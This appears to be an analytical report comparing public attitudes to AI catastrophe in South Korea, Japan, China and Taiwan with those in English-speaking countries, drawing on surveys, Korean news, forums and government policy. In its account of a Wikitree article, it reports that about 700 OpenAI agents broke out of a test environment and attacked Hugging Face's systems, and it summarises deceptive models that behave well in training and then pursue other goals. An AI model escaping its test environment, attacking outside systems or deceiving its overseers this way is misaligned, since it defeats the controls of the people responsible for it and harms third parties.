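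Existential risks were most common in European and Middle Eastern news, at 9.0% of the articles about harms, and least common in African news. The share in Asian outlets was therefore below 9.0%, but the Asian group includes far more than East Asia. GPT-4o, which classified the harms, put about 15% in a plainly wrong category when tested on 1,060 harms that people had already classified.

Leading American newspapers also seem to focus more on AI's present than on its distant future. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three US dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculation. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the effects of generative AI mentioned most often in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal were those on society and the economy. Americans who worry about extinction may not have gotten the idea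 from daily newspapers.

American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but most of the difference also appears in coverage of other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 English-language articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified the moral of each article and judged whether it was positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the estimated chance that an article was negative.

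| Subject | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Other subjects | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists wrote more negatively about AI than journalists elsewhere, but less negatively than they wrote about other topics. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

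This adjustment, which compares only articles with the same sentiment, may remove some of the concern the researchers want to measure, since an article can be negative because it reports that AI is dangerous. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence. Neither result shows what most people in China read, since few of them get their news in English.

### Whether Korean readers meet catastrophe as foreign news

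Extinction warnings might reach South Koreans mainly as foreign news, about what Americans believe and what American companies do. Five articles from September to December 2026, all about events or opinion abroad, illustrate how this can happen. They show how Korean journalists handled foreign stories, including whether they asked a Korean expert or explained what the news meant for South Korea. Because all five have foreign subjects, they can't show what share of Korean articles about catastrophe cover foreign news.

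#### A resignation and a rebuttal

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day the news site Wikitree published 채 (2026), *"AI 때문에 2030년까지 인류 멸종 가능성" 경고하며 앤트로픽 퇴사... 일파만파*, about his resignation. Coxon said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make an AI's aims match what people intend), publicly agreed and gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years.

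채 treats the warning seriously. The article explains why AI that designs its own successors could escape human control, and notes that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. It also mentions a letter in which about 1,400 AI researchers ask the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. South Korean readers would therefore learn of a global danger whose proposed remedy depends on the US government.

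Eight days later, the technology site ZDNet Korea reported the opposite view in *앤드류 응 "AI 멸종론은 공상과학...업계가 공포 부추겨"* (남혁우, 2026). Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford University, had told Bloomberg TV that extinction scenarios were much closer to science fiction than to science. He suspected that publicity was one motive for the warnings, and wanted companies and governments to focus on problems they can already see, such as the misuse of AI for hacking. The article also presents Coxon and Hubinger's fears, so readers get both sides of the argument, though only from non-Koreans.

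남혁우 attributes the 10% estimate to Coxon, but 채 quotes it from Hubinger's own post, so Hubinger is more likely to be the source. An earlier ZDNet Korea headline said Coxon had warned of "humanity's ruin within ten years", which sounds much more certain than a one-in-ten chance. It also paired the resignation with news that OpenAI had hired an expert, combining the threat to humanity with the competition between two companies.

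#### Scenarios and polls

On 21 September Wikitree published 채 (2026), *인류가 'AI' 때문에 멸종한다면... 구체적인 멸종 이유 3가지*, a longer article based on a BBC video. It describes three ways in which AI could end humanity: hacking of power grids and nuclear plants, release of a biological weapon, and single-minded pursuit of a goal that leaves no room for people. For the first, 채 describes a real incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The article quotes two experts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell compares asking how AI would wipe us out to asking a chimpanzee how humans would wipe out chimpanzees.

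News from abroad can be substantive. A careful reader of this article would probably know more about the arguments for existential risk than most survey respondents in any country.

The other two articles are about public opinion. *“AI가 무섭다”…美 10명 중 9명, 기술 발전에 ‘기대보다 우려’* (임, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reported CNN's September poll of Americans. The headline begins with "AI is scary" in quotation marks, so it presents concern as fear, as the Korea Daily's report on the same poll did.

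On 1 December the site AI Post published an article contrasting attitudes toward AI in the United States and China. Its headline, *미국은 "AI가 인류 멸망시킨다" 떨 때, 중국은 택시기사도 AI 드라마 본다?* (진, 2026), translates roughly as "While Americans tremble at the thought of AI destroying humanity, even taxi drivers in China watch AI-made dramas?" Most of the figures come from Gallup, which asked about worry in general and found that 74% of Americans were worried about AI. The headline's reference to extinction is 진's addition. The comparison does not include South Korea.

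#### Korean voices and Korean companies

Neither 남혁우 nor 진 quotes a Korean expert or official, and the leading voices in the two Wikitree articles are foreign. Korean readers also encounter warnings of catastrophe from Koreans, such as the one former science minister Choi Ki-young gave in October, but that example doesn't show how often Koreans raise the subject.

Any test also needs a comparison with ordinary AI news, because the leading AI companies are American and much Korean coverage will be about the United States whatever the subject. Samsung, SK Hynix and the internet company Kakao were prominent in the coverage that Kim and Jung studied, so Korean companies and executives evidently have a large part in ordinary AI news. Koreans have almost no part in the five articles. This fits the idea that coverage of catastrophe is more foreign than other AI news, though five hand-picked articles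 are weak evidence.

A proper test would compare a random sample of Korean articles that contain the words *illyu myeoljong* (인류 멸종, human extinction) and AI with a sample of AI articles in general. For each article, researchers would record where the event happened and whether the first person quoted was Korean. With 200 articles in each group, a gap of more than about ten percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers would have to read the articles, because the website section is a poor guide. Wikitree put both of its extinction stories under "economy", and only one of the five articles, the one in Segye Ilbo, appeared under international news.

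Taiwanese media cover some dangers from AI as domestic news. Kung cites a Liberty Times report from April 2025 with the headline that China was abusing AI to intensify "cognitive warfare", with 510,000 disputed messages in three months, according to Taiwan's National Security Bureau. Another report, from February 2025, covered a ban on soldiers uploading official documents to generative AI. Both present AI as part of a threat that people in Taiwan already take seriously, though neither is about a catastrophe. If Taiwanese media start to cover catastrophic misuse of AI, they may well do so through stories about China, with little influence from American researchers.

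### Readers' comments in South Korea

Kim and Jung also studied the comments Korean readers left under the articles on Naver. For each article, they collected up to ten comments with the most likes minus dislikes. That could have produced more than 560,000 comments, but they found only 68,393. At least 88% of the articles must therefore have had fewer than ten comments, and a small number of much-discussed articles probably supplied a large part of the total. Commenters are unlikely to be typical readers, and the selection favours comments that other users liked.

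The largest topic in the comments was short selling, especially of Korean chipmakers' shares, and the second was smartphones. Together they made up 15% of the comments analysed. On the measure of similarity to known risks, misuse and the disruption of industries scored highest, at about 0.51 each. Job losses came fourth but were not in the top five for news articles. Kim and Jung conclude that the public has its own concerns about AI and doesn't simply adopt those of the media. The differences between the scores are small, though, and both lists include misuse, disruption and governance.

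Some readers brought up loss of control. One compared ChatGPT to the film The Terminator and predicted that machines would overpower people and keep them as servants. The topic model placed this comment in a topic that the researchers named "cryptocurrencies and damages". Anyone who saw only the topic names would have missed it, so the lack of an extinction topic doesn't mean that nobody wrote about extinction.

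Another commenter wrote that people who call for AI regulation would be "labelled as enemies of AI and disappear". This resembles Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment from the English-language forum LessWrong in which a future AI punishes everyone who did not help create it. The Korean commenter may have known the idea or invented the same joke independently.

### Zhihu and other forums

*Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024) used topic models and related methods to study discussions of AI risk on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. The discussions focused mainly on the short-term risks of ChatGPT for the spread of information and the long-term risks of AI for human society. But users tended to see AI as a low-harm risk that people take on voluntarily, even though it left them feeling uncertain.

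Zhihu users mostly named threats to national security and to their own income. They responded mainly by learning more about AI and by relying on the industry's development. The first response closely resembles that of the packaging designer in Zhejiang who saw no option but to keep learning. The second treats more AI as part of the solution, which is almost the opposite of supporting a pause. Kuang and Liu's results describe themes, so they don't show what proportion of users thought an AI catastrophe was likely.

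Censorship also affects what researchers can find on Zhihu, the microblogging service Weibo and the video site Bilibili. Censors have already removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and a post that blames the government for reckless AI policy is less likely to stay online than one about reckless companies in California. Censorship could explain some of the emphasis on national security, which is a safe way to express concern.

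Each of the other large forums attracts different users. DC Inside, a South Korean site where people can post anonymously, has a board called "The Singularity Is Coming" (특이점이 온다). The singularity is a predicted moment when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow. The board's regular visitors have chosen a subject that most South Koreans rarely discuss, and its name suggests more anticipation than dread. Volunteer managers can delete posts and block users, so a board of enthusiasts could gradually lose users who disagree.

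In Japan, 5channel is also anonymous, while many people on X keep the same username and have followers to consider. In Taiwan, PTT is an old text-based bulletin board, and Dcard began as a site for university students. It is unclear how common posts about extinction are on any of these sites, and even an accurate count would reflect a site's most active users, perhaps only a handful of them. To compare the sites fairly, researchers would need to use the same search terms and dates for each and count authors as well as posts.

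### English-language forums and translated books

Many of the arguments about AI and extinction took shape on English-language forums, especially LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and the more technical AI Alignment Forum. Contributors there write essays of several thousand words, and others reply at similar length. Comments on Naver are often much shorter. Kim and Jung dropped almost a third of the comments they had collected, mostly for containing three words or fewer. News comments and specialist forums serve different purposes, so the difference in length doesn't show that Korean readers think less carefully about AI.

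Some ideas from these forums now reach Korean readers through the news. In covering Coxon's resignation, 채 explains deceptive models, which behave well in training and pursue other goals once people rely on them. Hubinger described the same possibility on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019. The search tags on 채's second article include "P둠", a Korean spelling of "p(doom)", which is English slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. An editor presumably added the tag because they expected at least a few Koreans to search for it.

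Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has been available in Chinese, Korean and Japanese since at least 2017. In a Wikitree article, 채 calls it a foundation of AI safety and retells its best-known example, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips removes humanity because people might get in the way. Far more South Koreans will have read such summaries than the book itself, which is long and difficult.

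Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more briefly and directly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that anyone who builds superhuman AI with current methods will cause human extinction. It is unclear how many people in East Asia have read the book. Publishers translate many American bestsellers, so a local edition would be weak evidence of interest in AI catastrophe. Sales figures would be better evidence, as would reviews in which Korean, Japanese or Chinese scientists say whether they accept the argument.

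## Why attitudes differ from those in English-speaking countries

The gap in attitudes is older than ChatGPT. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, Americans were already far more likely than any of the four East Asian publics to expect mostly harm from AI. Chatbots, the chip boom and the extinction warnings of 2023 came later, so they may have widened the gap but did not start it.

American concern about AI also jumped between 2022 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the increase lasted, with 50–52% of Americans more concerned than excited in every year from 2023 to 2026. Religion and survey habits don't change that fast, so something else must explain the jump. If Americans had kept their 2022 views, their gap with South Korea in 2025 would have been 22 points instead of 34, and their gap with Japan 10 points instead of 22.

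Part of what needs explaining is why people in English-speaking countries are so worried about AI. In August 2025, YouGov found that 31–36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in five Western European countries. Japan's answers to Pew in 2025 were almost the same as Germany's. But Italians and Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans, so high concern is not limited to English-speaking countries.

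Most proposed explanations address differences in worry about AI. On the few survey questions that asked directly about catastrophe, South Koreans answered much as Americans did, so there is little difference to explain.

### How much survey habits can explain

Pew Research Center's 2025 figures allow an estimate of how much midpoint responding could matter. In that survey, 60% of Americans took a side: 50% were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Only 38% of South Koreans took a side. Suppose that Americans kept their beliefs but became as reluctant as South Koreans to take a side, and that people left both sides in the same proportion. The share remaining on each side would be 38/60, or about 0.63:

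mainly concerned: 50% × 0.63 ≈ 32%

mainly excited: 10% × 0.63 ≈ 6%

The share of people who are mainly concerned would fall by 18 percentage points even if nobody changed their mind. The table shows the same calculation for Japan, where 44% took a side.

| | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, actual | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| United States with South Korea's reluctance | 32% | 60% | 6% |
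| South Korea, actual | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| United States with Japan's reluctance | 37% | 54% | 7% |
| Japan, actual | 28% | 55% | 16% |

The habit of choosing the middle answer could therefore account for up to 18 points of the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea, and up to 13 points of the 22-point gap for Japan. But it can't explain why the mainly excited group (last column) is more than twice as large in South Korea as in the United States, because moving people to the middle can only shrink that group. People with weak opinions would probably move first, but that changes little. If opinion follows a bell curve, an American public with as large a middle group as South Korea's would be about 34% mainly concerned and 4% mainly excited.

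These estimates are upper limits, because some people in the middle do have mixed feelings, as the Ipsos and Hankook Research results suggest. A large middle also appears outside East Asia, since 53% of Germans chose it.

The best-known study of the habit, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), compared how high-school students used rating scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and American students chose extreme answers most often. The differences were small and rarely changed how the countries' averages compared. The study did not cover South Korea or mainland China, and no known study has measured the habit in polls about AI.

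Other answers suggest the habit of choosing middle options is not very strong in South Korea. When Pew asked about jobs in 2026, respondents could say that AI would make little difference, but 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs. In China, Gallup's 93% is far from the middle. A habit of agreeing with pollsters, or preference falsification, would distort Chinese results more.

Pew's survey method doesn't seem to explain the gap. Pew interviewed South Koreans and Japanese by phone, while most Americans answered online. But it also interviewed Canadians by phone, and 45% of them were mainly concerned about AI.

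### Growth through technology

South Korea has few natural resources and became rich through manufacturing. According to *The Country That's Madly in Love With AI* (2026), children learn at school about the country's strength in chips, cars and ships, and many Koreans see technology as their livelihood, so they don't see AI as a vague threat. Someone who grew up in a poor village and retired in a flat in Seoul has seen new machines arrive many times while life mostly got better.

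If this experience makes people calm, older people, who lived through the fastest growth, should be the calmest. Pew found the opposite in most countries, with older people more concerned than younger people. South Korea is one of the few countries with no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which fits the explanation. But only 6% of South Koreans over 50 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 52% of those under 35, so many older people may not have thought much about it.

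The idea that living through rapid growth makes people more relaxed about AI does not fit Japan well. There, 38% of over-50s, the group old enough to remember the boom before 1990, were mainly concerned, compared with 14% of under-35s. The long stagnation after the boom may have offset its effect. Taiwan also grew very fast, and young people there also see more benefit in AI than older people do. The explanation is plausible for China, but there are no comparable figures by age. Many older Chinese workers also remember the layoffs of the 1990s, which left them afraid of being left behind.

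General economic optimism doesn't explain South Korean attitudes either. The Goethe-Institut notes that the country has spent more than 5% of its GDP on research, but it also describes limited social mobility and widespread pessimism.

### A national stake in AI

South Koreans may welcome AI because their country earns so much from it. In *第一个被AI做大的国家，现在怎么样了？* (roughly, "How is the first country that AI made big doing now?"), the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports that semiconductors make up 41% of South Korean exports. It adds that Korean companies earn 83% of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

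Excitement about AI did not rise with the boom, which suggests that South Korea's economic stake in AI does not drive opinion there. The combined profits of companies on the country's main stock index grew by 348.5% in the first half of 2026, but 21% of South Koreans were mainly excited about AI in Pew's 2026 survey, compared with 22% a year earlier. South Koreans also took a practical view of AI before the boom. In an eight-country survey published in 2021 and cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), they stood out for stressing how useful AI is.

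The United States fits this explanation even less well. The leading AI companies are American, so if the explanation were right, Americans would be among the people most enthusiastic about AI, but they are not.

A national stake in chips better explains the gap between people's hopes for the country and their hopes for themselves. Profits grew 348.5%, but would have grown only 11.8% without Samsung and SK Hynix, so people can easily see the boom on the news without seeing it at home. Huxiu also reports 285,000 fewer jobs for people aged 15 to 29, with 94% of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. Taiwan's economy similarly depends on chips, but no survey has tested whether that affects attitudes there.

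A stake in AI can also make people fear competitors. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the Korea Herald's reaction: "Korea cannot afford to fall behind competitors in AI." South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* describes the rush that followed to set up new laboratories and partnerships at Korea's largest companies. But official talk of a race is evidently not enough to make the public enthusiastic, since Japan's government used almost the same words in its 2025 AI plan, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, and the Japanese public remained unenthusiastic.

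### War, North Korea and ageing

People who live within range of North Korean artillery might have little worry left over for AI. This would affect how much priority they give AI risk more than whether they believe in it. The evidence from other places is mixed. Israelis, who were at war, were more excited about AI than any other public in Pew's 2025 survey. But in Gallup's survey, negative feelings outweighed positive ones in Egypt and Palestine, which fits the idea that strain makes people more negative about AI, the reverse of the argument about North Korea. South Koreans were also the most likely of nine publics to call preventing extinction a global priority, so the threat of war hasn't stopped them from treating that danger as important.

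An ageing population makes AI more useful, because a country with too few young people needs machines to care for the old and fill jobs. *South Korea's Unrivaled AI Optimism* (2026) links the country's enthusiasm for AI to its fertility rate, the lowest in the world. The Straits Times' *Singing, dancing and getting dumped by AI on South Korean TV* (2026) adds that many South Koreans live alone and that AI now helps with care and counselling.

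An ageing population may give a government a reason to promote AI, but it doesn't seem to make ordinary people keener on it. If it did, Japan should be at least as enthusiastic as South Korea, because its population is older. Italy also has an old population and few births, and half of Italians are mainly concerned about AI.

### Friendly robots in fiction and religion

China is far more enthusiastic about AI than Japan, which is the opposite of what a popular theory predicts. According to the theory, Japan should be the most enthusiastic of the four publics because Japanese people grow up with kind robots, such as the comic-book hero Astro Boy, while Americans grow up with The Terminator. Its supporters often add that Shinto and Buddhism draw a less sharp line between people and things than Christianity does. Yet even Sweden, which has neither tradition, had a larger share of people who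 were mainly excited in 2025 (22%, compared with 16% in Japan).

The theory fits attitudes toward physical machines better than attitudes toward software. In the ISSP survey, Japanese and South Korean respondents were unusually comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Perhaps stories about robots make people more willing to be near robots but don't affect what they think of software that writes reports.

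Fiction may also reflect existing opinion. The Straits Times describes a South Korean reality show in which three celebrities dated AI avatars on a tablet. One avatar got stuck singing karaoke until its screen went blank. The broadcaster probably commissioned the show because it thought viewers already found AI more funny than frightening.

### Trust in government and other individual traits

People who trust their government to control AI have less reason to worry about it, and within individual countries they do tend to worry less. Pew found that 66% of South Koreans who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 40% of those who were mainly concerned. In Japan, the figures were 52% and 32%.

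For a trait to explain a gap between countries, it has to affect attitudes and also be more common in one country than in the other. Roughly,

contribution to the gap = effect within a country × difference in how common the trait is

Trust in regulation explains little of the gap in concern about AI between South Korea and the United States. Pew's figures imply that about 12% of South Koreans who trusted their country to regulate AI were mainly concerned, compared with 22% of the rest. But trust was only 11 points higher in South Korea (55%) than in the United States (44%), so this 10-point difference accounts for about one point (10 × 0.11) of the 34-point gap. Japanese people trusted their country less (41%) than Americans did, so if trust explained the gap, they would be more worried than Americans. Australians and Canadians trusted their countries to regulate AI more than South Koreans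 did, yet were about three times as likely to be mainly concerned.

The calculation treats the link as causal and could miss a wider effect. If most people trust the government, newspapers may present AI as under control, which could calm even people who don't trust the government. Pew also interviewed South Koreans at an unusual time, in early 2025, during the crisis over President Yoon's impeachment.

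Trust in government fits China much better as an explanation, since some parents there see regulation as a reason to feel safe using AI. But Pew surveyed neither China nor Taiwan, and respondents are most likely to misrepresent their views when asked about the government.

Brauner and colleagues cite a large 2025 cross-cultural study by Wang, which used a standard set of cultural dimensions and found that individual traits matter more than national culture. They also cite research linking fear of AI to neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety, in both China and Germany. In the ISSP data, only about 5 to 7% of the variation is between countries. These results are good evidence against a single Asian or Western view of AI, but they don't show that individual traits cause the national gaps. Anxious people may worry more about AI everywhere, but that explains why Americans worry more than South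 Koreans only if more Americans are anxious.

### Familiarity through use

Frequent users of AI tend to trust it more and worry about it less, according to Gault's account of the Gallup survey. Several Western countries with heavy use are nevertheless among the most worried, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Both patterns can be true at once. Suppose that in country A 60% of people use AI heavily, and that 60% of these users and 80% of everyone else are worried. In country B only 30% use it heavily, and 20% of the users and 40% of the others are worried. Average worry is

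A: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 80% = 68%

B: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

AI users are 20 points less worried than non-users in both countries, but worry is twice as high in the country with twice as many users. Something other than use must make both groups more worried there, such as alarming news or a large number of office jobs that AI could do.

Concluding from the two averages alone that using AI makes people worry would be an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. The reverse mistake is to assume that the country with more users must be calmer because users are calmer. In this example, if use does reduce worry, giving AI to everyone in A would lower its average from 68% to 60%, still far above B's.

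The real American figures are a little like country A's. Gallup found that 74% of Americans were worried about AI, and Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that the figure was 68% among daily users. If every American used AI daily and worried as much as daily users do now, the share who worry would fall by only six percentage points.

Even that may be too hopeful, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. As employers make AI compulsory, more of its users will be people who never wanted it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust in the AI industry had declined since October 2025 while use kept rising.

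Familiarity with AI doesn't explain South Korea's calm either. In Pew's 2025 survey, 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 47% of Americans, and another 21% had heard nothing. In South Korea, hearing a lot goes with 20 points more excitement. By the formula used for trust, South Koreans would be about five points more excited if they had heard as much as Americans, which would widen the gap between them. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot, the highest share of any country, but few people there had used generative AI at the time. Heavy use may be one reason for enthusiasm in China, though enthusiasm could just as well lead to heavy use.

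### Where the warnings come from

English speakers may be more worried because they hear more warnings. Most of the researchers who warn about extinction write in English, and many work for American companies. Neri and Cozman, cited by Brauner and colleagues, argue that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risks that have led to few incidents. South Korean civil society has concentrated on other problems. APC (2025) describes concerns about hate speech and privacy violations by a chatbot, surveillance, and biased, opaque and unstable systems.

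The jump in American concern fits this explanation fairly well. Between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, leading researchers called for a pause in AI development and then warned of extinction. But ChatGPT also spread in this period, so the effect of the warnings cannot be isolated. American concern then stayed flat until at least June 2026, though the warnings continued.

South Koreans and Americans gave similar answers about a rogue AI but very different ones about AI in daily life. This suggests that warnings are not the main cause of the gap, which would then be largest on questions about catastrophe. Perhaps South Koreans hear enough of the warnings through foreign news to believe them, while worry about AI in daily life depends on local scandals and campaigns. Warnings may also make people more negative about AI as a whole.

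Some prominent people in East Asia have warned about AI, including Zeng Yi in China and the former minister Choi Ki-young in South Korea, but they don't amount to a movement. A study by Wen and Chen, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people in Taiwan who follow science news and respect scientific authority tend to view AI more favourably. A warning from Taiwanese scientists might therefore have an unusually large effect, since it would reach the people most inclined to view AI positively.

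### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | South Korea | Japan | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint responding | Up to about half the gap in worry | Up to about 60% of the gap | Poor fit | Poor fit, as few choose the middle |
| Growth through technology | Good fit | Poor fit by age | Plausible | Poor fit by age |
| National stake | Explains hopes for the economy | Poor fit | Plausible | Untested |
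| War or ageing | Weak | Ageing fits badly | Weak | Untested |
| Friendly robots | Comfort with machines only | Comfort with machines only | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Trust in government | About one point | Wrong direction | Good fit, hard to verify | Untested |
| Familiarity | Wrong direction | Poor fit, as use was low | Plausible, cause unclear | Weak |
| Fewer local warnings | Possible for worry, poor for catastrophe | Possible | Hard to separate from censorship | Untested |

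The Japanese tendency to choose the middle option and the change in American attitudes since 2022 can together explain most of the gap between the two countries in Pew's survey. In 2022, 38% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI and 15% were mainly excited. If Americans had been as reluctant as the Japanese to take a side, those figures would have been about 32% and 12%, close to Japan's 28% and 16% in 2025. There is reason to be cautious about this explanation, because the 2019 World Risk Poll found a large gap between the two countries before American attitudes changed.

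The same calculation for South Korea gives 27% mainly concerned and 11% mainly excited, compared with the actual 16% and 22%. That leaves a difference of about 11 points in each figure, for which growth through technology is the best available candidate explanation. China's gap is larger. Trust in the state and the experience of rapid growth could both explain it, but their effects are hard to separate because the same government takes credit for the growth.

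Pollsters could cheaply test whether midpoint responding explains the gap in concern by offering the middle answer to a random half of respondents in South Korea, Japan and the United States and withholding it from the other half. If the gap nearly disappeared among those without a middle answer, midpoint responding would be its main cause.

*Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a plan to give the whole population a free chatbot with no usage limits from December 2026. Researchers could test whether familiarity changes attitudes by interviewing the same people before and after they start using it. Because everyone gets access at once, the researchers would need a comparison group abroad, perhaps in Japan. They could also check people's reports of their own use against Microsoft's estimates, which come mainly from data sent by devices rather than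 from survey answers.

Researchers could test the effect of warnings by showing one group of South Koreans a warning under Choi's name, a second group the same warning under an American researcher's name, and a third group no warning, then asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is. The explanation based on growth through technology is harder to test because researchers can't control how people grow up. But a survey could compare South Koreans of the same age whose families gained a lot from industrialisation with those whose families gained little. If the two groups are equally calm about AI, that would be evidence against the explanation.

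## Whether public opinion in East Asia can support international safety rules

A pessimist about international AI safety rules could argue like this:

1. Governments accept costly international limits only when their own public presses for them.
2. The public presses for limits on AI only if it worries about a catastrophe.
3. People in East Asia worry less about AI than people in English-speaking countries do.
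4. Therefore public support in East Asia will be too weak for governments there to accept such limits.

Surveys like the one Diego-Rosell describes can be used to compare regions, but a comparison alone doesn't show whether public opinion in East Asia can support international safety rules. If a government acted once 30% of voters were worried, a country where 40% were worried would act, even if the American figure were 70%. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or what it would be.

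### What governments have done so far

All four governments have adopted laws or rules on AI. South Korea, Japan and China have also signed international statements about its dangers.

| Place | Measure | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Security assessment for public services that could sway opinion |
| China, Japan, South Korea | Bletchley Declaration, with 25 other countries and the EU | 1 November 2023 | Recognises that AI could cause catastrophic harm; no obligations |
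| South Korea | AI Seoul Summit, hosted with Britain | 21–22 May 2024 | 16 companies promise to publish safety plans and hold back models that they can't make safe enough |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Opened 27 November 2024 | Tests models and studies their risks |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Passed 26 December 2024, in force 22 January 2026 | Safety duties for the largest models and for "high-impact" uses; labels on AI-made material |
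| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Passed 28 May 2025, fully in force 1 September 2025 | National plan and guidance for companies; no fines |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Passed 23 December 2025, in force January 2026 | Principles that ministries must turn into rules; no fines |

Public pressure is very unlikely to explain the South Korean law. President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him on the 14th. Parliament voted on the AI law on 26 December, according to Choi in *Shaping AI*, a report on a workshop at the Goethe-Institut in Seoul. Few voters can have been thinking about AI at the time, and most adults still knew little or nothing about the law a year later. Public opinion could still have mattered if legislators assumed that voters would approve.

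Officials and experts also seem to have driven South Korea's international work. The Seoul summit continued a series that the British government had begun at Bletchley Park. KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026) describes a later example, a meeting hosted by the British embassy in May 2026 on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries. The speakers were officials, researchers and professors. Kim Myuhng-ju, who heads the Korean AI Safety Institute, announced a Korean edition of the report there. The institute had mapped 26 domestic cases onto the report's framework, covering technical safeguards, risk management, misuse and false answers. The cases seem to be mostly examples of safety work rather than accidents.

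Japan is a partial exception. In its outline of the AI bill, the Cabinet Office justified the bill by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about AI. Public worry was therefore part of the official case for the law. But the law contains no fines and mostly promotes AI, which is an odd response to anxiety unless the government thought that having someone in charge would reassure people.

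Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, a government body, published a draft AI law in July 2024, and legislators passed the law 17 months later. This suggests an official process, but the public may still have influenced it.

China's top leaders have led its diplomacy on AI. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. China did not sign the statement that ministers from 27 other countries issued in Seoul. Wong reports that after meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Wong writes about two presidents, a senator and several academics, but hardly mentions the Chinese or American public.

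### Whether costly limits need public pressure

These examples show that East Asian governments can act on AI without much public pressure. A pessimist can reply that none of the measures placed much burden on governments or companies. The promises companies made in Seoul were voluntary. The largest fine under the South Korean law is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. Hosting a summit can bring a government good publicity.

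Nuclear weapons are a harder test. South Korea's authoritarian government was secretly working towards a bomb when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. It gave up the plan because the United States threatened to withdraw support, and Taiwan ended its own programme in 1988 for much the same reason. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll published in 2022, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, yet South Korea remains in the treaty. So a government can accept a major limit without public pressure, and keep to it when most people would prefer not to.

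The best reply is that both places depended on American protection, and Washington wanted the limit. If Washington doesn't want an AI agreement, nobody else has that kind of leverage over Seoul or Taipei. The leverage may also be shrinking. In August 2026, Trump ordered cuts to joint military exercises and the South Korean president renewed calls for military independence, as reported by DeSilver (2026), in *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.*

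China's government faces no competitive elections, but it sometimes gives way to public anger. It announced a large plan against air pollution in 2013 after months of complaints about smog, and it dropped its strict Covid controls in December 2022 after street protests. In both cases, people were reacting to something they had experienced directly, whether smog they could see or being locked in their own flats. If the first AI catastrophe is also the worst, people will have had no such experience beforehand, and their anger could come too late to help.

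Governments may be able to adopt international safety rules as long as the public does not object. Political scientists call this a permissive consensus, in which people have no strong view and officials can go ahead until the drawbacks become visible. How long that would last depends on what an agreement limits. Requiring tests before release would delay new chatbots, many of them American, but would hardly affect chip sales. A cap on the computing power that companies may use to train AI would reduce demand for chips, which make up about two fifths of South Korea's exports. Workers at memory-chip plants would soon form opinions about such a cap, even if they had none about AI catastrophe.

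### Whether pressure has to come from fear of catastrophe

In late August 2024, South Koreans learned that users of the messaging service Telegram were sharing sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, teachers and soldiers. On 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such material. Public anger contributed to this new AI-related law within about a month, without people needing to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

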